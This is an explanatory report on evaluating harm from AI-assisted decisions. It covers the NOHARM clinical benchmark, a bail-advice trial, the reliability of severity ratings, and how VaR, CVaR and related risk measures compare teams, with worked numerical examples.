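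NOHARM uses the lowest weights at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of AI systems. Neighboring weights put about 97% of pairs of systems in the same order. This stability is useful for a leaderboard, but it isn't evidence that a severe error is three times as bad as a moderate one. It also doesn't guarantee that a comparison between two groups of physicians would be equally stable.

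### What NOHARM found

Following the AI's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the safest system and 24.6% with the least safe. Reassuring every patient without tests or treatment could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions. A benchmark that counted only dangerous recommendations would have missed most of these errors, and a system that recommends very little could look safe. In the first version of NOHARM, GPT-5 made few recommendations by default and became safer when prompted to make more. Gemini 2.5 Flash made more recommendations by default, and the same change in prompt made it less safe.

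These results are for AI alone. The researchers also ran a randomized study in which 101 American generalist physicians gave 606 responses. Physicians with AI help scored higher than those with conventional resources, but lower than many AI systems alone. They often left out the AI's valuable recommendations. When they consulted the AI, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more didn't score higher. The researchers calculated that if the physicians had added all the AI's recommendations to their own, the combined answers would have scored higher than both the physicians and the AI, though no physician worked this way.

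The study's main outcome is an average of severity-weighted scores. A higher average could come from fewer severe errors or from many small improvements. The study's summary compares the groups on this score but doesn't give a severe-harm rate for each group, so it doesn't establish that AI help made severe errors less common. Even with those rates, this would be hard to determine from 606 responses. A suitable weighted average may make a separate tail measure unnecessary, depending on what the measure is for.

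### Which baseline to use

A loss of 0 means no harm relative to some alternative. NOHARM scores each answer against the best decision its experts could identify. An AI system with the potential for severe harm in 24.6% of cases looks dangerous by that standard, but helpful compared with doing nothing, which has that potential in 37% of cases. NOHARM argues that the comparison with doing nothing matters because many patients can't easily see a specialist. It is much less relevant to a patient who already has a competent doctor, for whom the useful comparison is between the doctor with the AI and the doctor without it.

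The baseline also affects which cases fall in the tail. Suppose a patient with advanced cancer has a loss of 95, which the best possible care would have reduced only to 90. Another patient has a treatable infection and a loss of 40, which the best care would have reduced to 0. If researchers score the raw outcomes, the cancer patient is the worst case. If they subtract the loss under the best available decision, the infection patient is the worst case, with a score of 40 compared with 5 for the cancer patient. The tail of the raw outcomes may consist mostly of patients whom no decision could have saved, in which case even a much better team would barely improve it.

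To use the human alone as the baseline for a single case, we need to know what the person would have decided without the AI and what would have happened next. The same radiologist can read an X-ray with and without the AI in an experiment, but only one decision takes effect in real use.

### When nobody sees the other outcome

A judge who requires cash bail doesn't find out whether the person would have committed a crime if released without it. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. The problem is smaller when the decision is to run a test. For example, an ultrasound usually shows whether a child has intussusception.

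The trial by Ben-Michael's team took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. An algorithm recommended one or the other based on the defendant's age and criminal history. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

A miss is a signature bond followed by a new crime, which the researchers can observe. A false alarm is cash bail for someone who wouldn't have committed a crime on a signature bond, which they can't. But Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that they can still work out the difference in false alarms. Because the assignment was random, the share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of those people got either a signature bond or cash bail. If ten fewer of them got a signature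 bond in one group, then ten more must have got cash bail. An invented example shows the calculation:

| Out of 1,000 people in each group | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 130 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 590 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 280 |

With the advice, there are 20 fewer misses and ten more false alarms. The total number of false alarms is unknown, so it could have risen from 50 to 60 or from 150 to 160. Either way, if one unnecessary cash bail is ℓ times as bad as one miss, the total loss changes by −20 + 10ℓ, and the advice helps as long as ℓ is less than 2.

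The proof assumes that the advice affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. This assumption could fail if a judge told people about the advice. The proof also assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in later ones. To make this more plausible, the researchers used only first arrests. They also scored each decision only by what would have happened on a signature bond. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for someone who would have committed a crime under either type of bail, even though it didn't prevent the crime.

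In about 1,900 hearings, judges agreed with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw its recommendation, but the advice made no significant difference to how well they classified people. When a judge required cash bail and the algorithm would have released the person, nobody could see what would have happened after release, so the method gives only a range of possible results for the algorithm alone. That range still shows that the algorithm alone did worse than the judges, with more unnecessary cash bail.

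This method recovers only the difference in mean loss between groups. A tail measure generally needs the distribution of losses in each group, and part of that distribution cannot be observed. The misses are observed, though, so a trial of this kind can still count the most serious ones, such as violent crimes by people given a signature bond.

NOHARM avoids the problem by asking experts to rate actions that nobody took, but its losses are then expert opinions about what might have happened.

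### How reliable are severity ratings?

Physicians often disagree substantially about how severe a harm is, even for incidents in real care. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, a 2023 paper on an early medical model from Google, notes this disagreement and describes its own harm ratings as subjective.

Raters may disagree most about the severe cases, which affect a tail measure most. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate AI responses about mental health. A single expert's ratings of the severity of potential harm had a reliability of 0.19, where 1 means that all the variation comes from real differences between responses. Averaging the three experts' ratings increased the reliability to 0.41. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes responses, partly because they held different views about what an AI should do. Averaging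 more ratings can reduce random error, but it doesn't resolve disagreements of principle.

A small check in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) provides similar evidence. A clinician regraded 20 clinical facts that two language models had already graded for importance. Of the seven facts the models had graded as critical, the clinician agreed on three and put the other four one grade lower. The clinician agreed with the models on 11 of the remaining 13. Seven facts are very few, but the paper acknowledges that its critical grade may be given too readily.

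Low agreement scores can also make ratings look less reliable than they are. *IatroBench* (2026), which measures harm by omission, had two physicians rate 100 responses on a five-point scale, and most of their scores were 0 or 1. Kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, tends to fall when nearly all ratings land in the same few grades. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for adjacent grades was about 0.58 for the two physicians, which is moderate agreement. The clustering of scores is a fair defense of the ratings overall, but it also means the comparison contains little evidence about how well physicians agree on severe harm.

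The NOHARM researchers point to much higher agreement, with 95.5% of their ratings concordant. However, ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for the same action count as concordant, even though they mean mild, moderate and severe harm from leaving it out. The figure shows that the experts agreed on what to do, which is easier than agreeing on how harmful an omission would be. The unanimity rule is a better answer to the objection, because one physician with an unusually harsh view can't get an error graded as severe. The researchers also accept that their ratings reflect how academic medical centers practice.

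AI raters don't remove the difficulty. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite research in which different language models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They use the median of five models to limit the influence of any one model.

A few grading mistakes can greatly distort a measure of the worst cases. If 10 of 1,000 cases are truly severe and raters wrongly grade 1% of the others as severe, about half the cases graded severe are mistakes. NOHARM's experts graded each action in advance, so the same action gets the same grade whether or not the physician had AI help. The grades may still be wrong, but the experts could not have favored one group of physicians over the other.

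## What are value at risk, CVaR and coherent risk measures?

A *risk measure* is a rule for turning the losses researchers have scored, often across thousands of cases, into one number. The mean loss is a risk measure, but rare events hardly affect it. Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) focus on the tail, where the largest losses are. Both come from finance, where they describe how much money an investment could lose.

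Two invented teams show the difference. They read the same kind of X-ray, and the losses are again 1 for an unnecessary scan and 100 for a serious miss.

| In 1,000 cases | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary scans | 200 | 100 |
| Serious misses | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 89.9% |
| Mean loss | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| VaR at 1% | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR at 1% | 1.0 | 10.9 |

Team B is more accurate and has the same mean loss, so most researchers would prefer it. VaR doesn't distinguish the two teams either, but CVaR is almost 11 times as high for Team B.

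### How VaR and CVaR work

Both measures need a *tail fraction*, α, which is the share of worst outcomes they cover. If L is the loss in a randomly chosen case, VaR is the smallest loss that at most a share α of cases exceed:

VaR = smallest t for which P(L > t) ≤ α

With α at 1%, VaR is 1 for both teams. A cutoff of 0 is too low, because 20% of Team A's cases and 10.1% of Team B's have a higher loss, but none of Team A's cases and only 0.1% of Team B's exceed 1. Team B's VaR would still be 1 if its serious miss had a loss of a million. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) treats this as a very serious shortcoming, because VaR doesn't measure how bad the losses beyond it are.

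CVaR is the average loss over the worst share α of cases. The worst 1% of 1,000 cases is ten. Team B's worst ten are one serious miss and nine unnecessary scans, with an average loss of (100 + 9) / 10 = 10.9. Team A's worst ten are all unnecessary scans, so their average loss is 1. In *Expected Shortfall*, Carlo Acerbi and Dirk Tasche describe VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases. They describe their own measure, which is the same as CVaR, as the expected loss in those cases.

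The choice of tail fraction affects the two measures differently:

| Tail fraction | VaR, Team A | VaR, Team B | CVaR, Team A | CVaR, Team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.99 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.05% | 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |

Team B's VaR stays at 1 until the tail fraction drops below 0.1%, then jumps to 100. CVaR rises gradually as the tail fraction shrinks, and Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that it never jumps. A small, arbitrary change in the tail fraction can therefore transform a comparison based on VaR but not one based on CVaR. A large change still matters for CVaR, since the two teams tie at a tail fraction of 20%.

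*Expected shortfall* usually means CVaR. Rockafellar and Royset (2015), in *Superquantile/CVaR Risk Measures*, prefer the name "superquantile" for uses outside finance. Many papers give a confidence level instead of a tail fraction, so their CVaR at 99% is CVaR at 1% in this report.

Rockafellar and Royset also give limits on CVaR that require only the mean and standard deviation of the loss. CVaR is never below the mean, and never exceeds it by more than the standard deviation divided by √α. With α at 1%, the upper limit is ten standard deviations above the mean. For Team B this limit is 31.9, about three times the true CVaR, so a reader with only a published mean and standard deviation could rule out only very bad tails.

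### Equal losses at the cutoff

Severity scores usually take only a few values, so the cutoff for the worst 1% often falls inside a group of equal losses. Team B has 100 unnecessary scans, but only nine of them fit into its worst ten cases. It doesn't matter which nine, because they all have the same loss. It does matter that the calculation uses nine, and two simpler rules don't:

| Cases averaged for Team B | Number of cases | Result |
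|---|---|---|
| Losses above VaR | 1 | 100 |
| Losses equal to or above VaR | 101 | 1.98 |
| Exactly the worst 1% | 10 | 10.9 |

Averaging only the losses above VaR is impossible for Team A, which has no such losses. Averaging all losses equal to or above VaR covers about 10% of Team B's cases instead of 1%, which removes most of the difference between the teams.

The three rules give the same result if no group of equal losses sits at the cutoff. Rockafellar and Uryasev's original paper, *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, treated "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" as other names for CVaR. Their 2002 paper uses mean shortfall for the average of losses above VaR, and tail VaR for the average that also includes every loss tied at VaR. A study that reports one of these figures should therefore explain how it handled ties.

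The worst share isn't always a whole number of cases. The worst 1% of 250 cases is two and a half cases, so the third-worst case gets half the weight of each of the other two. If the three highest losses are 100, 10 and 1, CVaR is (100 + 10 + 0.5) / 2.5 = 44.2. In a study of 50 cases, the worst 1% is half a case, so CVaR at 1% is the highest loss observed, and sampling error can be very large.

### The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

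Rockafellar and Uryasev found that CVaR is also the answer to a minimization problem:

CVaR = min over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α

Here t is a trial cutoff. The term max(L − t, 0) is the amount by which a loss exceeds that cutoff, or 0 if it doesn't. E averages this excess over all cases, and dividing by α concentrates it on the worst share. Adding t back turns the excess into a loss. The formula then takes the lowest result that any cutoff produces. For Team B at 1%:

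| Cutoff t | Average excess | Divided by 0.01 | Plus t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1495 | 14.95 | 15.45 |
| 1 | 0.099 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 9.0 | 19.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The total is lowest, at 10.9, when the cutoff t is 1, which is the VaR. Raising t by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the total but also reduces the excess in every case above the cutoff. When t is below 1, about 10.1% of Team B's cases are above it, so the reduction is 0.1 × 10.1% / 1% = 1.01, which is more than the 0.1 added, and the total falls. Once t reaches 1, only 0.1% of cases are above it, so raising it further gives a reduction of only 0.01 and the total rises. The total is therefore lowest where the share of cases above the cutoff first falls to α or below, which is how VaR is defined.

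If exactly a share α of cases lies above VaR, a range of cutoffs gives the same lowest result, and VaR is the lowest cutoff in that range. For Team B at a tail fraction of 0.1%, every cutoff from 1 to 100 gives a CVaR of 100, so VaR is 1.

The formula handles ties without a special rule, but it is mainly useful for choosing between designs. A hospital might want the alert threshold that gives the lowest CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that searching over the alert threshold and t together gives the same answer as calculating CVaR separately for every threshold. They also show how to limit CVaR at several tail fractions while minimizing something else, such as mean loss. For investment portfolios, where losses are proportional to the amounts invested, searching jointly makes very large problems manageable. A hospital comparing only three displays can calculate CVaR for each one separately.

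### The four coherence axioms

In 1999, Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions, or axioms, that a sensible risk measure should meet. They were thinking mainly of banking regulation. A measure that meets all four is a *coherent risk measure*. In the table, ρ is the measure, and L and M are two losses.

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for assisted decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If L ≤ M in every case, ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M) | If AI help leaves no patient worse off, the score can't get worse |
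| Translation invariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c | If a new procedure adds harm c to every case, the score rises by c |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kL) = kρ(L) for k > 0 | Counting harm in days instead of weeks multiplies the score by seven |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M) | Two units together score no higher than the sum of their separate scores |

Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, points out that a popular risk measure, the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation, violates monotonicity. Suppose every patient waits an extra day for a result, which counts as a loss of 1, and AI help then spares one patient in ten the wait. The mean loss falls from 1 to 0.9, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.3, so the mean plus one standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.2 even though nobody is worse off.

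Translation invariance means that shifting the baseline by the same amount for every patient can't affect a comparison. The axiom doesn't cover subtracting the loss under the best available care, because that loss varies from patient to patient.

Positive homogeneity is the most disputed of the four axioms. Rockafellar reports that researchers have questioned it on several grounds, and defines a broader kind of coherence without it. One might object that harm ten times as large can be more than ten times as bad, but this is less of a problem for severity scores, which should already reflect how bad each outcome is. The axiom covers only a change of units, not a change in the relative weights of severity grades.

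CVaR satisfies all four axioms, while VaR satisfies all but subadditivity. However, coherence is fairly easy to satisfy. The mean, the single worst loss, and even the loss in one case chosen in advance are all coherent measures. The axioms are a good reason to be wary of VaR, but they can't show that CVaR at 1% is the right measure for a particular hospital.

### How VaR fails subadditivity

Imagine two hospital units that each have a 4% chance of a disaster in any given week. A disaster causes a loss of 100, and the two units' risks are independent.

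| | One unit | Both units together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 4% | 7.84% |
| VaR at 5% | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR at 5% | 80 | 103.2 |

Each unit has a VaR of 0 because it has a loss in fewer than 5% of weeks. Together, the units have at least one loss in 7.84% of weeks, so their combined VaR is 100, even though their separate VaRs add up to 0. A hospital with a VaR limit could reduce its reported risk to 0 by having each unit report separately.

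This can't happen with CVaR. One unit's worst 5% of weeks consists of 4% with a loss of 100 and 1% with no loss, which averages 80. Both units have a disaster in 0.16% of weeks, for a combined loss of 200. The other 4.84% of the combined worst 5% consists of weeks with one disaster, for a loss of 100. The combined average is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 = 103.2, well below the two units' separate averages added together, 160.

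VaR can also be lower for the more dangerous arrangement. If both units depend on the same AI system and always have their disasters in the same week, the total loss is 200 in 4% of weeks and 0 in the rest. The combined VaR at 5% falls back to 0, while CVaR rises to 160.

Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that the CVaR of a combined loss can never exceed the sum of the CVaRs of its parts. In the hospital's worst 5% of weeks overall, each unit's average loss can't be higher than its average in its own worst 5%. The hospital's CVaR is the sum of the two units' average losses in the hospital's worst weeks, so it can't exceed the sum of their CVaRs.

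The proof depends on treating ties at VaR correctly. If researchers average every loss equal to or above VaR, each unit scores 4, because its VaR is 0 and the average covers all weeks. The two units together score 102, more than the 8 they get by adding their separate scores. Acerbi and Tasche use a similar example, with two risky bonds that never default together, to show that this version of the tail average isn't coherent.

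Subadditivity applies to losses that are added together, such as the weekly totals of two units or the harm from two decisions about one patient. It doesn't guarantee that pooling two lists of cases gives a CVaR between the separate figures. Suppose one hospital has a loss of 100 in 0.1% of its cases, and another has a loss of 10 in 5%. CVaR at 1% is 10 for each, but 14.5 if researchers pool equal numbers of cases from both. It rises because the rest of the worst 1% now consists of losses of 10 from the second hospital, whereas the rest of the first hospital's worst 1% had no loss.

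### CVaR as a test of case mix

CVaR has another definition, which involves reweighting the cases. Give each case a weight w, so that the weights average 1 and none is more than 1/α. CVaR is the highest mean loss that any such weights can produce:

CVaR = max over w of E[wL], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

Mathematicians call this the *dual* form, and Rockafellar and Royset call the set of permitted weights the "risk envelope". At 1%, no weight can exceed 100. The mean loss is highest when the worst 1% of cases get a weight of 100 each, which uses up the total weight. Team B's ten worst cases therefore get 100 each, its other 990 get 0, and the result is again 10.9.

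The weights can represent a change in case mix. In the intussusception example, the share of X-rays showing the condition rose from one in twenty to one in two. This gives each sick child's X-ray ten times its original weight and each healthy child's about half. No weight exceeds 10, so CVaR at 10% bounds the mean loss after the change. If the teams moved to a hospital whose case mix differed this much from their own, the mean loss would be at most 1.99 for Team B and 1.0 for Team A.

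The true figure would probably be much lower, because a hospital that sees more cases of a dangerous kind would also see more that the team handles correctly. Suppose all of Team B's serious misses come from a rare condition that makes up 1% of its cases, and the team misses one in ten of those cases. If the condition became ten times as common, the team's mean loss would rise to about 1.09.

The limit also depends on two assumptions. The first is that each kind of case has the same losses in the new hospital as in the original data, which would be false if doctors at the new hospital trusted the AI more readily. The second is that the original data include every kind of case, because reweighting can't add a condition that is missing from the data.

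A tail fraction that suits realistic changes in case mix may be too large to reveal disasters. CVaR at 1% allows some cases to become 100 times as common, a change few hospitals will experience. At 50%, no case can become more than twice as common, but CVaR is 0.40 for both teams, twice the mean, because all of each team's errors fit into the worst half of its cases.

### Spectral measures

CVaR gives equal weight to every case inside the tail and none to the cases outside it. A *spectral measure* is a weighted average of the losses in which a worse loss never gets less weight than a better one, so the weight can increase gradually as losses get worse. Rockafellar and Royset show that this is equivalent to a weighted average of CVaRs with different tail fractions.

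A simple example is half the mean loss plus half the CVaR at 1%, which is 0.60 for Team A and 5.55 for Team B. Another is the "second-order superquantile", which averages CVaR over all tail fractions from 0 to α. At α = 1%, it is 1.0 for Team A and 33.7 for Team B. Team B's value is about three times its ordinary CVaR because the second-order superquantile gives extra weight to the most extreme losses.

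VaR puts all its weight on one point in the ordering and none on anything worse, so it is not a spectral measure. Spectral measures are coherent, but researchers who use them have to justify an entire set of weights instead of one tail fraction. Readers comparing two teams may find it easier to interpret the mean and one or two CVaRs side by side.

### Why bank regulators replaced VaR

International banking rules long relied on VaR. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets those rules, decided to replace it with expected shortfall for calculating how much capital banks need against trading losses. It did so mainly because VaR doesn't capture the size of losses beyond the cutoff. A bank could have a low VaR while holding investments that rarely lost money but lost very large amounts when they did, much like Team B.

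The Committee's 2016 standard replaced VaR at 1% with expected shortfall at 2.5%. If losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The change matters more for banks whose extreme losses are larger than a bell curve would predict. The standard kept VaR for checking banks' models against actual results, which is easier with VaR because supervisors can count the days on which losses exceeded it.

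The banking precedent is good evidence that VaR can miss serious risks, but weaker evidence that CVaR will work well in studies of human-AI teams. Banks measure losses in money and get new results every trading day, while a medical study may have a few hundred cases and severity scores that experts disagree about.

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes using both measures to compare workflows with and without AI. Perrier worries that AI might reduce average errors while adding a small chance of catastrophic failure. One proposed model draws most losses from an ordinary distribution and a small share, ε, from one with extreme losses. Perrier illustrates the approach with a simulated delivery business, in which AI might take over tasks such as picking goods in a warehouse.

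Data on AI failures are scarce, so Perrier suggests starting with figures from similar technology, such as older warehouse robots, and having experts choose ε until real results are available. CVaR would be very sensitive to that choice. If Team B made two serious misses per 1,000 cases instead of one, its mean loss would rise from 0.20 to 0.30, but its CVaR at 1% would rise from 10.9 to 20.8.

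## When does a tail measure say more than the average?

Team A and Team B have different CVaRs at 1%, but the same mean loss and the same CVaR at 20%, which is 1.0. The 20% values match because that tail includes every case with any loss. When a tail is that wide, CVaR equals the mean loss divided by the tail fraction, so it ranks teams exactly as the mean does.

### When CVaR repeats the mean

The simplest example is a study that counts every error as 1. Suppose a team gets a share p of its cases wrong. If p is smaller than α, the worst share α of cases contains all the errors plus some correct decisions, so the average loss there is p/α. If p is larger than α, errors fill the whole tail and the average is 1. Therefore

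CVaR = min(1, p/α)

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, use this formula to show that a classifier trained to make the fewest errors also has the lowest possible CVaR. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) adds that if every model's error rate is above α, CVaR is 1 for all of them and can't rank them. In the intussusception study, if half the X-rays show the condition, the radiologists alone, the team and the AI alone all have error rates of 18% or more, so CVaR at 1% is 1 for each. CVaR at 50% would double each error rate, leaving their ranking unchanged.

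Grading errors by severity doesn't always help. Suppose that no loss is negative and at most a share α of cases has a loss above 0. The worst share α then contains all of those cases, and zeros fill any remaining places. The total loss in the tail is the same as the total loss in the whole study, but CVaR divides it by α times as many cases. Therefore

CVaR = mean loss / α

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves in Proposition 2 that, for scores where higher is better, CVaR moves exactly with the mean if results below the best possible score are rarer than the tail fraction α. Team B meets this condition at a tail fraction of 20%, because only 10.1% of its cases have any loss, and its CVaR is 0.20 / 0.20 = 1.0. Team A is on the boundary, with a loss in exactly 20% of cases. A lemma in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional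 Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) covers the boundary too, so Team A's CVaR is also 0.20 / 0.20 = 1.0.

This can happen with real AI systems. Bourigault and colleagues studied language models that review and revise their own answers. They found the best way to divide a testing budget for estimating the mean, and the best way for estimating CVaR with a tail fraction of 10%, then scored the difference between the two divisions from 0 (identical) to 1. The median difference was 0.000 on questions about financial reports. The models failed more often on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and there the median difference was between 0.08 and 0.33.

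### Choosing the tail fraction

CVaR adds information beyond the mean only if losses differ in size and α is smaller than the share of cases with any loss in at least one condition. If 5% of decisions do some harm with AI help and 4% do without it, CVaR at 5% or 10% only repeats the comparison of means. When α is just below that share, CVaR adds very little. For example, Team B's CVaR at 10% is 1.99, while its mean divided by α is 2.0.

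The tail fraction can also be too small. At 0.05%, Team B's CVaR is 100 whether it makes one serious miss in 1,000 cases or ten, because serious misses fill the tail either way. Between these extremes, when losses take only three values, CVaR has a simple form. If s is the small loss, S the large one and q the share of cases with the large one,

CVaR = s + (q/α) × (S − s)

For Team B at 1%, this is 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.9. The researchers chose α, s and S, so here CVaR measures only q, the rate of serious misses. A study with three levels of loss could report that rate directly, and more readers would understand it. CVaR is more useful when harm has many levels, such as days in hospital, and any cutoff for "serious" would be arbitrary.

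Researchers should choose α before they see the results, so that they can't pick the value that gives the largest difference. Earlier data can guide the choice. If about one case in ten involves some harm and one in 1,000 involves serious harm, an α of 1% is reasonable. Reporting the share of cases with any loss would also let readers check whether CVaR could have differed from the mean.

### Decisions, cases or people

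A tail can consist of the worst decisions, the worst cases or the people with the worst results. Suppose 100 clinicians each make the same number of decisions, and 1% of all decisions are severe errors. A severe error has a loss of 1 and every other decision has a loss of 0.

| | Every clinician errs in 1% of decisions | One clinician always errs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1% | 1% |
| CVaR at 1% over all decisions pooled | 100% | 100% |
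| CVaR at 1% within each clinician's decisions, then averaged | 100% | 1% |
| CVaR at 1% across the clinicians' error rates | 1% | 100% |

The pooled figure is the same in both hospitals, although one needs to stop a dangerous clinician and the other may need a better display. CVaR across clinicians shows the difference even though every loss is 0 or 1, because averaging each clinician's decisions first produces error rates, which can take many values.

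A tail measure can also show whether models make errors on the same cases, which the average error rate does not. Zhai and colleagues describe five models that are each wrong on 10% of cases, with no two wrong on the same case. CVaR at 10% is 1 for any one of them. If each case goes to a randomly chosen model, no case has more than a one-in-five chance of a wrong answer, so CVaR at 10% across the cases' error rates is 0.2. If all five models were wrong on the same cases, it would be 1. The average error rate is 10% in all these situations.

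Two papers from late 2026 compare pooled CVaR with CVaR calculated within each case and then averaged. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) proves that the averaged version is never higher than the pooled one. The pooled version applies one cutoff to all outcomes, while the averaged version applies a separate cutoff within each case, which limits a case that always goes badly to its own small share of the result. The two calculations always agree for the mean, so the choice between them doesn't matter when reporting only averages.

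*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) argues for the pooled version on safety grounds, because averaging lets good results for most patients offset very bad results for a few. Mandi and colleagues also prefer it for anyone who handles a stream of cases. Both papers make a good argument against the averaged version, but the pooled version can't show whether severe errors are concentrated in a few people or cases. Detecting that also requires CVaR across people or cases.

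Luck can make a clinician look worse than others who are equally good. If 100 equally good clinicians each made 100 decisions with a 1% risk of severe error, the unluckiest would usually make four or five severe errors. A severe error rate of 5% for the clinician with the worst record would therefore be weak evidence that this clinician is worse than the others.

Estimating the tail within a single case requires repeated results for that case. Bourigault and colleagues could estimate it for each of 50 questions because a language model can answer the same question many times. Mandi and colleagues point out that with only one result per case, researchers can't estimate this tail without a model of what else might have happened. People are harder to test repeatedly because they may remember the case. Using many readers helps, as in the British mammography trial, where 50 people read the same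 180 cases, but the worst results for a case may then reflect weaker readers, chance or both.

The baseline matters more for CVaR than for the mean. Mandi and colleagues compare two routes. One always takes 30 minutes. The other usually takes 40, but takes only 5 on the one day in ten when a tunnel opens.

| | Steady route | Tunnel route |
|---|---|---|
| Mean travel time | 30 | 36.5 |
| CVaR at 10%, travel time | 30 | 40 |
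| Mean delay compared with the faster route that day | 2.5 | 9 |
| CVaR at 10%, delay compared with the faster route | 25 | 10 |

Subtracting the faster route's time lowers both means by the same amount, so the steady route stays 6.5 minutes ahead. But the tunnel route now has the better CVaR, even though it is slower on nine days out of ten. Scoring medical decisions against the best available care could reverse a comparison in the same way, so researchers who use CVaR need to justify the baseline as well as the weights.

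### Worst-group measures

A hospital may worry more about bad decisions concentrated in one group of patients than about scattered ones. Pooled CVaR at α is an upper limit on the mean loss in any group that makes up at least a share α of cases. This limit is often useless when the loss is simply 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. If a team gets 10% of cases wrong, CVaR at 10% is 1, because the worst "group" consists of exactly the cases it got wrong, which nobody could have identified in advance.

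*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) avoids this by defining groups through recorded characteristics. The method estimates the average loss for cases with given characteristics, then finds the highest average loss in any subpopulation of at least a chosen size. Suppose errors depend only on age, with a 30% error rate among the oldest tenth of patients and about 8% among the rest. The worst tenth then has an error rate of 30%, which a hospital could act on. But the method can't find a badly served group if no recorded characteristic sets it apart.

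Researchers can also define the groups themselves and report the result for the worst one. The worst group may change from sample to sample, so the confidence interval should include the uncertainty about which group is worst. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) does this by drawing 1,000 new samples from the test data, with replacement, and taking the result of whichever group is worst in each.

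### Should the tail decide which team is better?

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, implies that the mean is enough. *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) describes the best action under this theory as the one with the highest average utility, and a loss as a utility with the sign reversed. If a serious miss has a loss of 100 and an unnecessary scan has a loss of 1, one miss is as bad as 100 unnecessary scans. Team B makes one more miss than Team A but orders 100 fewer unnecessary scans, so the teams are equally good. Anyone who still prefers Team A should give a miss a higher loss.

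On this view, CVaR counts severity twice, first in the losses and again by ignoring most of the smaller ones. Suppose a third team makes one serious miss and orders only nine unnecessary scans in 1,000 cases. Its CVaR at 1% is 10.9, the same as Team B's, even though it orders 91 fewer unnecessary scans. CVaR also ranks it below Team A, which orders 200 unnecessary scans, although its mean loss is 0.109, about half of Team A's. Over many cases, the mean determines the total harm, so a hospital that chose by CVaR could do more harm overall.

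CVaR uses the same uncertain weights as the mean, so its supporters can't defend it just by saying that nobody knows the correct ones. If a serious miss had a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, Team B's mean loss would rise from 0.20 to 1.10 and its CVaR at 1% from 10.9 to 100.9. CVaR ranks Team A first for any weight that makes a miss worse than a scan, which may appeal to people who can't agree on a number. But it does so by not counting the extra scans.

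A better response to uncertain weights is to calculate the mean for a range of them. Verma and colleagues use a medical version called *net benefit*:

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the probability of disease at which a clinician would act. A t of 1% means accepting 99 false alarms to find one sick patient. Researchers can plot net benefit for many values of t and see where the preferred option changes. The earlier threshold of 144 false alarms per miss in the intussusception study also marks where the preferred option changes, and it gives a hospital more to discuss than a single CVaR would.

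Unequal harm is a more serious objection to the mean. Suppose AI help reduces the number of missed diagnoses among 1,000 patients from 100 to 80. It may have prevented 20 missed diagnoses and caused none, or prevented 100 and caused 80 in other patients. Neither the mean nor pooled CVaR can distinguish these cases, because both use only the list of losses in each condition. *What's the Harm?* (2022) measures the change for each person, and the CVaR of those changes is the average effect on the worst-affected share. AI help would have no effect on the worst-affected 8% of patients in the first case, but would cause a missed diagnosis for each of them in the second.

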